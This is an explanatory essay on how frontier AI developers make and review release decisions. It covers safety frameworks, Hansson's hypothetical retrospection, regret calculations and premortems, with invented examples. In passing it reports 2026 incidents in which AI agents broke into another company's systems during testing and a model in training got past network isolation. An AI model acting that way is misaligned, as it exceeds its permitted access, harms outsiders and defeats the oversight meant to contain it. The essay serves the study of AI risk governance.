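# Reviewing Past Deployment Decisions and Incidents at Frontier AI Developers

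## Release decisions, incidents and the kinds of review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and for each new model the company has to decide who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. A deployment decision is any such choice about making a model available to the public, to selected customers, or to the developer's own staff and systems. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that severe risks from AI could stem largely from a small number of these "go/no-go decisions". A company that decides to go ahead accepts some risk, even if nobody quantifies it. Their example is a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

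People can review a release decision before they make it, by imagining how it could turn out, or afterwards, either on a date set in advance or because something went wrong. Reviews are meant to improve the next decision, but reviewers may rationalise, finding reasons that make a past choice look justified. Both the aim and the risk became practical matters in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

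An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or a failure in running it, caused harm or unauthorised effects. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a late safeguard. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model's access was unauthorised, so the event was an incident whether or not it caused damage. It would have been a near miss if a second barrier had stopped the model at the last moment.

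### How a developer decides

The starting point is a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before work or release continues. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI wants safeguards during its development too, whatever the release plans. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

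The company tests a model to find out which side of a threshold it falls on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, describes evaluations with score levels that staff set beforehand, backed by outside experts and by red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scores alone do not decide the finding, which is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get better results from it. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

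The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders. The group considers whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership makes the final decision. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had organised this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. However, OpenAI says only that staff "may" take their determinations to the advisory group, which is weaker than "must".

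Anthropic arranges the same roles differently. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of the company's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This extra check is sensible because a company can nearly always point to a competitor.

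Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

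OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows the process at work:

- **7 August 2026.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before.
- **The following weeks.** OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.
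- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same post it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released the model, with a summary of the risks in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Access came in stages: only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

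A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards, accompanied the release. Developers can revise these documents after publication. OpenAI (2026) added a note about revised alignment tests on 22 September and an appendix on a new product a week later. Anyone who wants to know what the company knew on release day therefore has to check which version they are reading.

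OpenAI did delay the release, which came 27 days after the first warning, but it was judging its own safeguards against its own standard. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that users had disguised or reworded to get past its training, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining 8.5% is low enough, given the other safeguards behind the model, because that can't be determined from test results alone. Aviation has a firmer rule. American regulators say that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues think such limits would make it harder for a company to rationalize taking a risk. But they also think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for the decision, and that a hard limit would reward people for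 estimating low. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for now.

Another proposal is to require the company to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the people who decide receive it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases an aspiration. Buhl and colleagues note that critics in older industries blame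 safety cases for false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do.

### Why tests and internal use count

"Deployment" should cover more than a model's public release, because the main incidents of 2026 arose in tests before release, and a review of public launches alone would have missed them. eWeek described the model behind OpenAI's August overhaul as unreleased; it had reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

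Buhl and colleagues already use a broader definition of deployment, which includes releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so it plainly covers internal use. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which can give it more reach than the model a customer talks to. According to IT之家, OpenAI believes this access increases the risk.

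A sealed test is harder to classify as a deployment. Once a model with tools has a possible route to other people's computers, starting the test can hurt outsiders, and someone should be able to say afterwards who chose to start it and on what grounds. In July the seal failed, and OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone. It is fair to object that calling a test a deployment puts the decision before the evidence, since developers test models to learn whether they are safe to deploy, but the objection is a good one only if the test stays sealed.

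OpenAI's findings after the Hugging Face incident give another reason to look at tests. The company tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time of the incident, and it now believes they would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was assessing its own products, so this conclusion calls for some caution. If it is right, however, the protection already existed, and the decision most worth examining is the one to run the test without it.

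### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Reviewers usually know the outcome, which can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made.

To resist them, a reviewer has to ask separately whether the decision was sound, given what people knew or could readily have found out, and whether it ended well. The four examples below are invented.

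| | **Good outcome** | **Bad outcome** |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Tests show that a model is strong at hacking. The developer gives it to forty vetted security firms, monitors them and writes down what would make it withdraw access. The firms fix hundreds of flaws and nobody misuses the model. | The same developer takes the same care. An employee at one of the firms, with a clean record, uses the model to rob a bank before the monitoring team can cut him off. |
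| **Poor decision** | A developer skips its last week of tests to meet a launch date. The model has a serious weakness, but no attacker finds it before a routine update removes it. | A developer skips the same tests for the same reason. An attacker finds the weakness on the third day and steals customers' files. |

The two companies in the bottom row both decided to skip tests, but the one whose release went well will probably celebrate instead of holding an inquiry. Its cell, on the lower left, is the dangerous one, because people there come to believe that the skipped tests were a waste of time.

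Outcomes still provide some evidence about whether a decision was good. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that careful releases lead to an incident 5% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, and that an outsider thinks a given release is equally likely to have been careful or careless. If an incident occurs, the chance that the release was careless rises from 50% to 80%. If nothing happens, it falls only to about 46%. An incident is therefore a good reason to investigate, while a few months without one are very weak evidence that the company decided well. Once the reviewer has a full account of what people knew and how they reasoned, the outcome adds little evidence about the quality of the decision. It still matters for other purposes, such as compensating the victims and correcting the company's estimate of the risk.

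### Five kinds of review

Reviews happen at different times, which largely determines what they can examine. In the table, a decision record is a document, written at the time of a decision, that states the options, evidence, predictions, dissent and conditions for reversal. A transcript is the stored record of a model's reasoning, actions and tool results in one run.

| Review | When | What it examines | What it takes in | What it should produce |
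|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothetical retrospection** | Before the decision | Whether the choice would be defensible in each main future it could lead to | The options, including delay; the main ways each could turn out; present evidence | A judgement for each future, and a changed plan where the defence fails |
| **Premortem** | Before the decision, once there is a plan | Why the plan failed, on the assumption that it has | The plan, and people who know its weak points | A list of causes, with a safeguard or a warning sign for each |
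| **Scheduled review** | On a date set in advance, whatever has happened | Whether the reasoning and predictions held up | The decision record and the evidence since | A choice to keep, change or reverse the decision, with reasons |
| **Post-incident review** | After an incident | What happened, why, and what should change | Transcripts, staff messages, interviews, the decision record | An account of events and causes, and changes with an owner and a deadline |
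| **Look-back search** | At any time after the system has run, often once one incident has come to light | Whether similar incidents went unnoticed | Stored transcripts and logs, and a description of what to look for | A list of events, plus the number of records searched and the gaps in them |

Premortems and hypothetical retrospection, the two exercises that come first, are easy to confuse. In a premortem, reviewers assume the release has failed and look for causes, which helps them find weak points in a plan the company already favours. In hypothetical retrospection, they also consider futures in which the release goes well and futures in which the company waited and regretted it, so the exercise can give them reasons to reject the plan as a whole.

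Among later reviews, only scheduled ones will reliably cover a company that skipped its tests but had no accident. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which will revisit certain decisions made between reports to use powerful models internally. It will discuss how it made those decisions and whether they "appear reasonable" in light of noteworthy new information. This commitment is valuable because the review does not depend on an accident happening. However, the table of outcomes separates whether a decision was reasonable when it was made from whether it looks reasonable now, and Anthropic's test combines the two. A careful report would answer both questions. Anthropic will also commission an outside check about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

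OpenAI commits to documenting why it accepts any risk that remains after its safeguards, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This covers a good part of a decision record. After an incident, its response teams determine the root cause, scope and impact. A retrospective to document the lessons is required only "if needed", so the company can skip the step that would most benefit later decisions.

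A post-incident review gives investigators a pattern for a look-back search, and that search may turn up events that need their own review. Neither can start unless someone reports what they noticed. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six further incidents in September 2026 and begun rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Research has paid less attention to the later stages of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers unsolved problems from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep the survey manageable.

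## Hypothetical retrospection: judging a release from each future it could lead to

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised hypothetical retrospection because he thought ethics had little to offer people who must act without knowing what will happen. Hansson (2007) observed in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that moral philosophers mostly discuss acts with known effects and leave risk to risk analysts. The analysts' standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Under this method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people is as bad as killing one person for certain.

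Hansson thinks maximising expected value leaves out a lot that matters, such as whether the people at risk agreed to bear the risk. He also objects, more unusually, that hardly anyone sticks to the calculation after an accident. A company that had maximised expected value could often say that the accident was an acceptable part of a policy that was beneficial overall. Companies seldom say this, and instead admit that they should have done more or blame someone else. Hansson wants people to decide on grounds that they would still be prepared to give after a disaster.

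### How the method works

Someone may decline another drink after thinking about how they will feel the next morning. Hypothetical retrospection extends this reasoning to decisions with many possible futures, such as a release. Hansson calls these futures branches. A viewpoint is a moment in a branch from which the decision-maker imagines looking back on the decision.

Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends searching, for each option, for the futures in which it would be hardest to defend. A team that wants to release a model has to do this for both releasing and delaying it. The team should look far enough ahead to see the important consequences, but usually not much further, because the differences between the options become too uncertain to matter.

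They should also compare the options at a point when they would know the same things about each. Hansson's example is a choice between €10,000 next month and a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning €30,000 in a year. Someone looking back after one month wouldn't know whether the ticket had won, so the right viewpoint is a year from now. Similarly, judging a six-week delay after three weeks would be unfair, because customers would already be complaining but the tests wouldn't have finished.

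From each viewpoint, the decision-maker asks whether the choice was right given what they were justified in believing when they made it. Facts that came out later don't count, and neither do options that nobody had at the time. Hansson imagines a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If the building never catches fire, the owner can still defend the alarm, because when he bought it he had to prepare for a future in which it saved lives. Suppose instead that there is a fire and he wishes he had bought a much better sprinkler system. He may still have been right not to, if a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments. In each imagined future, he can defend his choice by pointing to the other futures he had to consider.

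The decision-maker also has to use their present moral values. Hansson argues that only these values bind them now, and that nobody has grounds for applying values they expect to acquire but don't endorse. Managers at an AI company may suspect that they will worry less about a risk once every competitor is taking it, but they can't use that future attitude to excuse a release today. They also needn't apply stricter values that they might come to hold but currently reject.

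Finally, the judgement covers everything that happens between the decision and the viewpoint. If a release harms people and the company later compensates them, the harm still counts.

Hansson's rule is to choose an option that would be acceptable from every viewpoint, if there is one. If there are several, any of them will do, since the choice has to be permissible, not the best possible. Often no option passes. For example, preventing a rare accident may take measures so expensive that they would be indefensible in the much likelier futures without one. Hansson regards this as a kind of moral dilemma and gives a fallback. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, with zero meaning no violation. The fallback is to choose the option whose highest f across all viewpoints is lowest.

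Hansson says that each f should already take account of the probabilities known at the time, so the method isn't meant to plan for the worst case regardless of how likely it is. He doesn't give a formula for including those probabilities.

### Regret, expected value and minimax regret

People often express the argument from foresight as a warning about regret, such as "don't do that, you'll regret it". Hansson thinks regret is a poor guide, because people can regret a decision because of things they had no way of knowing. Someone who declines to put their savings into a risky company may regret it when the share price soars, and still think they made the right decision. Predicted regret may also reflect values the person doesn't yet hold. In hypothetical retrospection, a decision is open to criticism only if the decision-maker had good reason at the time to choose differently.

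The method also differs from two rules that do their work with numbers. Let p(s) be the probability of future s, and u(a, s) the value of choosing option a if s happens. The expected value of the option is

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the futures. The rule is to choose the option with the highest EV.

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. Regret here is a quantity, not a feeling: the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there. If best(s) is the highest value that any option has in future s, then

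R(a, s) = best(s) − u(a, s).

The minimax regret rule is to find the largest R for each option and choose the option for which it is smallest. Both this rule and Hansson's fallback depend on an option's worst case. However, minimax regret compares results with what somebody would have chosen if they had known the future, a comparison that Hansson rules out.

Hansson accepts expected value as a guide when events are numerous. Suppose a country wants to reduce road deaths and expects 300 a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance evens out, so the calculation is a strong argument for compulsory belts. He denies that the same argument works for unique or very rare events, and the disasters that AI companies worry about most are of this kind.

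### A release with four possible futures

Suppose that a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Its ordinary safety tests went well, but the tests against determined attackers need another six weeks. Hospitals have asked for the model because criminals are already attacking them with other tools. The developer can release it to everyone now, start with hospitals and vetted security firms while the tests continue, or delay everything for six weeks. The staff consider four futures, looking back after three months in each:

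- **Quiet:** the safeguards hold and there are no major attacks.
- **Theft:** the safeguards have a weakness, and criminals who get hold of the model use it to steal customers' records. Six weeks of tests would find the weakness first.
- **Hospital attacks:** criminals use another company's model against hospitals during the six weeks. Hospitals with the new model can repair their systems in time.
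- **Blackout:** someone uses the model to shut down a regional power grid. A delay would reveal the danger, and the developer would shelve the model.

The values in the table are invented points for the overall good or harm to society.

| | **Quiet (80%)** | **Theft (10%)** | **Hospital attacks (9.9%)** | **Blackout (0.1%)** | **Expected value** | **Largest regret** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
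| **Release now** | 100 | −150 | 120 | −10,000 | 66.9 | 10,000 |
| **Staged release** | 70 | −20 | 110 | −3,000 | 61.9 | 3,000 |
| **Six-week delay** | 50 | 40 | −200 | 0 | 24.2 | 320 |

A developer who maximises expected value would release the model now, but one who minimises the largest possible regret would wait, because waiting is at most 320 points worse than the best option, while either kind of release could be thousands of points worse.

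In hypothetical retrospection, the staff have to judge each choice, not just add up its results. Here they score each cell from 0 (defensible) to 3 (gravely wrong).

| | **Quiet** | **Theft** | **Hospital attacks** | **Blackout** | **Worst score** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 0: customers got the model early and nobody was hurt | 2: staff knew the tests were unfinished and could have started with vetted users | 0: hospitals had the model in time | 3: staff had listed this danger and still gave everyone access | **3** |
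| **Staged release** | 0: most customers waited, for a reason the company could explain | 0: the company vetted and monitored users, which limited the theft | 0: hospitals had the model in time | 1: the company took care, but the people who lost power never agreed to the risk | **1** |
| **Six-week delay** | 0: customers waited while the tests finished | 0: the tests found the weakness | 2: hospitals had asked for help and the company could have given them access | 0: the tests revealed the danger | **2** |

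No option scores zero throughout, so the fallback applies and the developer chooses the staged release. The three methods produce three different decisions from the same facts.

Releasing now is scored as fine in the quiet future and gravely wrong in the blackout, which may look odd because the company made the same decision with the same information in both. The best explanation is that people in each future have reason to raise different complaints. The tests were unfinished in the quiet future too, but nobody there has a reason to bring them up. The highest score in the row is therefore the verdict on the decision, and a company shouldn't read the zeros as approval, because they mean only that nobody in those futures raised a complaint.

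The numerical methods also have weaknesses here. If the blackout had a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with the difference taken from the probability of the hospital attacks, the staged release would have the higher expected value, at 58.8 against 56.8 for releasing now. No developer can estimate such a risk precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so staff using it would choose the delay even if the blackout had a probability of one in a billion, but they would choose the staged release if they removed the blackout from the table.

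### Who chooses the futures?

Hansson leaves the search for futures to the person who is deciding. That is fine for a conscientious individual, but risky for a company with a launch date. Suppose the staff in the example prefer to release now, and leave out the theft and the blackout. Releasing now and the staged release then both score zero in every future they consider. Since the method allows any acceptable option, the company may release now and say that it followed the method.

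The staff could also keep every future and add one in which a six-week delay lets a reckless competitor take the lead and then cause a catastrophe. That isn't absurd, but someone could make a similar argument against almost any delay. If the staff score this future at 3, delaying comes out as bad as releasing hastily.

Hansson guards against this by telling people to look for the future in which each option, including their favourite, would be hardest to defend. That rules out both tricks if people follow it honestly, but it relies on a plan's advocates to think of the best case against it. A company would do better to give that job to people who oppose the plan, or at least don't benefit from it, and to settle the list of futures before anyone scores them. A premortem could supply some of the futures, but not those in which the company was wrong to wait.

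Honest scoring is also difficult, because a team that has privately made up its mind may start rationalising early. Having someone write the complaint in each cell from the point of view of the person harmed can partly remedy this. Hansson's theory supports this approach, because he thinks one advantage of imagining concrete futures is seeing who imposes a risk on whom.

Hansson adds a principle about such people: everyone has a moral right, which stronger considerations can override, not to have others expose them to risk. If nothing could override this right, ordinary life would be impossible, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Neighbors may drive near each other's houses, for example, because each benefits from being allowed to drive. It isn't enough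 for the total benefits to exceed the total harms, or for most people to be willing to accept the risk. For a frontier model, the developer would have to explain what people who never use it get in return for bearing the risk of a blackout. Better protection for hospitals might be an adequate benefit, but a higher share price would not be.

### Very unlikely catastrophes

The result in the example depended on the score of 1 for a blackout after a staged release. Someone else might say that nothing excuses taking even a 0.1% risk with a power grid, and score that blackout a 3. The worst scores would then be 3, 3 and 2, and the company would have to wait. Both scores seem reasonable to me as opening positions, and Hansson's rule can't determine which is right.

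He does say that probability is a legitimate argument within the method. If a precaution would help in only one future, that future's low probability counts against the precaution. But if an accident that everyone thought improbable happens, people have reason to ask whether that belief was justified. It is useful for a developer to ask this before the accident. If its 0.1% is a guess, it should imagine explaining the guess to people who have lost electricity.

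Expected value gives a definite answer, but that may not be an advantage. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) supposed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. That gives 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't think this calculation alone can prohibit the release, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have long argued about whether that is valid. If one also counts the people who might be born in future, using an estimate of 10^16, the same risk gives ten billion expected deaths. Experts who agree on the probability can therefore get very different totals, depending on whether they count future people.

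Häggström also points out that a risk that seems tolerable for one release may be intolerable for a series. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If a company accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. The invented developer's 0.1% risk of a blackout would grow to about 5% over fifty similar releases. Hypothetical retrospection can miss this accumulated risk, like any other method that examines one decision at a time. The remedy is to include a viewpoint several years in the future and ask whether the company could defend its general practice of releasing models on such terms.

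Hansson also argues that uncertainty generally widens the range of permissible choices. If a doctor knows that one drug cures 80% of patients like hers and another cures 70%, she should probably prescribe the first. If those figures are uncertain, she has more freedom to choose. This is sensible for the doctor, but a developer that applied the principle carelessly would gain freedom by testing less. I don't think Hansson is committed to that result, because he judges people by what they were justified in believing, and they also have to defend a decision not to find out more. Anyone using the method to judge a release should therefore include "run more tests" among the options, as the example does.

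### Does imagining hindsight add anything?

Hansson considers an objection to hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back from the future, but uses the same information and values they have today, so why not just think about the options directly?

He replies that imagining hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and can therefore change its result. Many severe accidents come from careless acts that look indefensible afterwards, and he thinks people could avoid such acts by picturing the aftermath first. His short version for risk managers is to make a decision they could still defend if an accident happened. He thinks this advice may be more useful to them than many cost-benefit analyses.

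This is a claim about psychology, and it could be wrong. A vivid disaster might remind people of a consideration they had neglected, such as the hospitals' request for help. It might also just frighten them into giving that disaster too much weight, which would bring outcome bias into a decision that has no outcome yet. One way to tell the difference is to ask which fact known today supports each bad score. If nobody can name one, the score should change.

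Hansson had no data from applications when he published the method. He left open whether it would also help people agree, but he hoped it might, because people disagree after an accident more often about who should have acted than about what they should have done. An experiment could give two groups the same release decision, ask only one to imagine looking back on it, and compare the objections each group found.

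### Turning the method into a program

Computer scientists have tried to automate the method so that machines could use it for their own decisions. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, worked from the later account in Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). They had to add some steps because Hansson doesn't specify how to compare branches.

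Their program receives a list of actions, the possible outcomes of each with their probabilities, and one or more moral principles. It starts by treating every action as acceptable in every outcome, and then looks for objections. An outcome of one action provides an objection to an outcome of another if the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Did the second outcome violate a principle that the first did not?
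2. Did the second action have a greater probability of violating that principle?

The second question keeps hindsight out of the judgment, because an action that turned out badly is open to objection only if the alternative was a better bet beforehand. The program chooses an action with no objections to any of its outcomes. If no such action exists, it adds up the probabilities of the outcomes without objections for each action, then chooses the action with the highest total.

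Kolker and colleagues tested hypothetical retrospection on an imaginary university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the library's computer has data showing that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. The program must decide whether to recommend the book, which would mean using the other students' data without their consent. A recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but carries a 5% chance that the other students find out. If passing is all that matters, the program recommends the book. It doesn't if the others finding out is five times as bad as passing is good, or if the researchers add a strict rule against misusing data, since every recommendation breaks that rule.

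The first two results are the same as those of expected value, as they must be when the only principle is to maximise value on a single scale. No objection can then succeed against the action with the highest expected value, because no alternative had a higher one, and every other action is open to at least one objection. The program therefore always chooses the action with the highest expected value, which in the release example is to release now. Its choices can differ from those of expected value only when it has several principles, or when its designers declare some goods to be immeasurably more important than others. This is far from what Hansson wanted, since he proposed the method as an alternative to maximising expected value.

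The program's fallback also differs from the one in Hansson's 2007 paper. It considers the probability of objectionable outcomes but not their severity. With the scores in the release example, it would still choose the staged release, which is acceptable in 99.9% of cases. But if victims of the theft also had a mild complaint against the staged release, with a score of 1, that figure would fall to 89.9%. The program would then choose the delay, which is acceptable in 90.1% of cases, while Hansson's rule would still favour the staged release because the complaint against the delay is more serious.

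Kolker and colleagues also acknowledge that combining incompatible moral theories can lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions, and that ranking some goods immeasurably above others makes the tiniest chance of a higher good outweigh any amount of a lower one. The program would therefore give up a lifetime's supply of free apples for a remote chance of a holiday in Hawaii. Somebody also has to provide the futures, so automation doesn't remove the most important opportunity for cheating.

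*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extended the program to plans with several steps. Its test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving the two-hour wait for his next delivery. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, but Carla may die instead. Stealing is the better choice under a theory that counts deaths, but an absolute rule against stealing forbids it. The people in charge of the system can rank the theories or treat them as equals. Like the old version, the new one judges each plan only from its endpoint, whereas Hansson also looks back from moments along the way. For a staged release, those moments would include the end of each stage, when the company still has time to stop.

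These are research prototypes with invented cases. Neither Hansson (2007) nor Kolker and colleagues (2023) report that an AI developer or regulator has used the method. OpenAI's commitment to document why it accepts a remaining risk resembles one row of the table of verdicts. To apply Hansson's method, the company would also have to fill in the rows for the options it rejected.

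## Premortems: assuming the release has failed and explaining why

A premortem is simpler than hypothetical retrospection and much better known. The American psychologist Gary Klein devised it because people who see a flaw in a plan often keep quiet while there is still time to fix it. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) explains that the leader announces that the plan has failed and asks what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary planning meeting. Anyone who points out a flaw is then doing what the leader asked.

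Klein demonstrated the problem in a class he taught in 2022. He gave people time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. Then he asked who had silently questioned it, and hands went up. One attendee, Patty McDermott of the American research organisation MITRE, had noticed some oddities in the order of events but assumed that Klein had a reason for them. A tester at an AI company who spots a gap in a release plan could easily assume that the company's leaders have a reason for it.

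### Klein's procedure

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, people work alone and write down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others adds a different one, and they keep going until the list is complete.
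5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

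McDermott says a team can finish a premortem in under 30 minutes, while MITRE's *Premortem*, her own organisation's guide, allows at least an hour and asks for six or more people. McDermott also adds a final step, in which everyone spends two minutes writing down what they can personally do to make the failure less likely.

### Running one for a model release

Klein's instructions leave a lot unspecified. The invented developer from the previous section can illustrate this. It chose to give its flaw-finding model to hospitals and vetted security firms while it finished its tests.

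The developer first has to decide who attends the premortem. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that leaving out key people creates blind spots. The developer needs the engineers who built the safeguards, the staff who ran the tests, whoever will monitor the model overnight, and preferably someone from a hospital. Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, think that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session.

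The Alliance also advises starting early, because people facing a deadline tend to avoid hard truths. For some decisions, starting early means starting before training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It points out that a developer can't revise certain design and training decisions once the weights are public. A premortem held the week before such a release would be too late to affect those decisions.

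The date of the imagined failure can also affect which causes people think of. If the failure happens a week after release, they will think of launch problems, such as a safeguard that doesn't work. If it happens a year later, they may think of problems that take longer to develop. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents, argues that developers should expect to discover some problems only after release, partly because people find ways to improve a model's performance and partly because small updates may not get a new risk assessment. It would be worth asking half the group to explain an early failure and the other half a late one.

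In Klein's premortem, the leader doesn't specify how the project failed. That works for an ordinary project, where failure usually means it didn't get built or nobody wanted it. A release can fail in more ways, and people will probably write about whichever one is already on their minds, so the leader could describe a few. *Deployment Corrections* includes a suitable example, in which journalists discover that opposition forces have used agents running on the company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The leader could add a failure before release, in which the model breaks out of a test and into somebody else's computers, as happened in 2026. Describing failures also narrows what people think about, so the team should start with a round in which the leader doesn't specify one.

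Finally, somebody has to answer each reason. Klein gives the whole list to the project manager, but the manager of a release usually wants it to go ahead. It would be safer to give each reason to a named person, who must change the plan or explain in writing why the company should accept the risk, and to have someone outside the project check the answers. The list might then include entries like these, which are invented:

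| Why the release failed | Who answers | Change to the plan | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security firm shared its login with a contractor, who used the model to steal records | Head of customer access | Tie each account to one named person | One account is active in two cities at once |
| The monitoring team saw the theft on a Friday night, but nobody on duty had the authority to cut off a customer | Head of monitoring | Give the duty officer that authority | A practice shutdown takes more than 15 minutes |
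| The remaining tests found a serious weakness, and managers argued for nine days about withdrawing the model | Head of product | Agree now which test results end access | Someone proposes moving the pass mark |
| The model found more flaws than the hospitals could repair, and someone leaked the list | Hospital liaison | Send each hospital only as many as it can repair | The number of unrepaired flaws keeps growing |

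All of these failures could happen even if the model were no more capable than the developer thought. They come from logins, working hours and indecision, which a test of the model's abilities won't reveal.

### What the 30% figure measured

Klein supported his method with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Later works have repeated the figure, including *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022).

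As Collins explains in *The premortem*, Mitchell and her colleagues found that people produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so the extra ones could be worthless.

In a 2016 experiment, which Collins also describes, Gallop and colleagues did measure quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with a proximity fuse, which detonates the torpedo near its target. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and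 plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious unforeseen problems, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting those.

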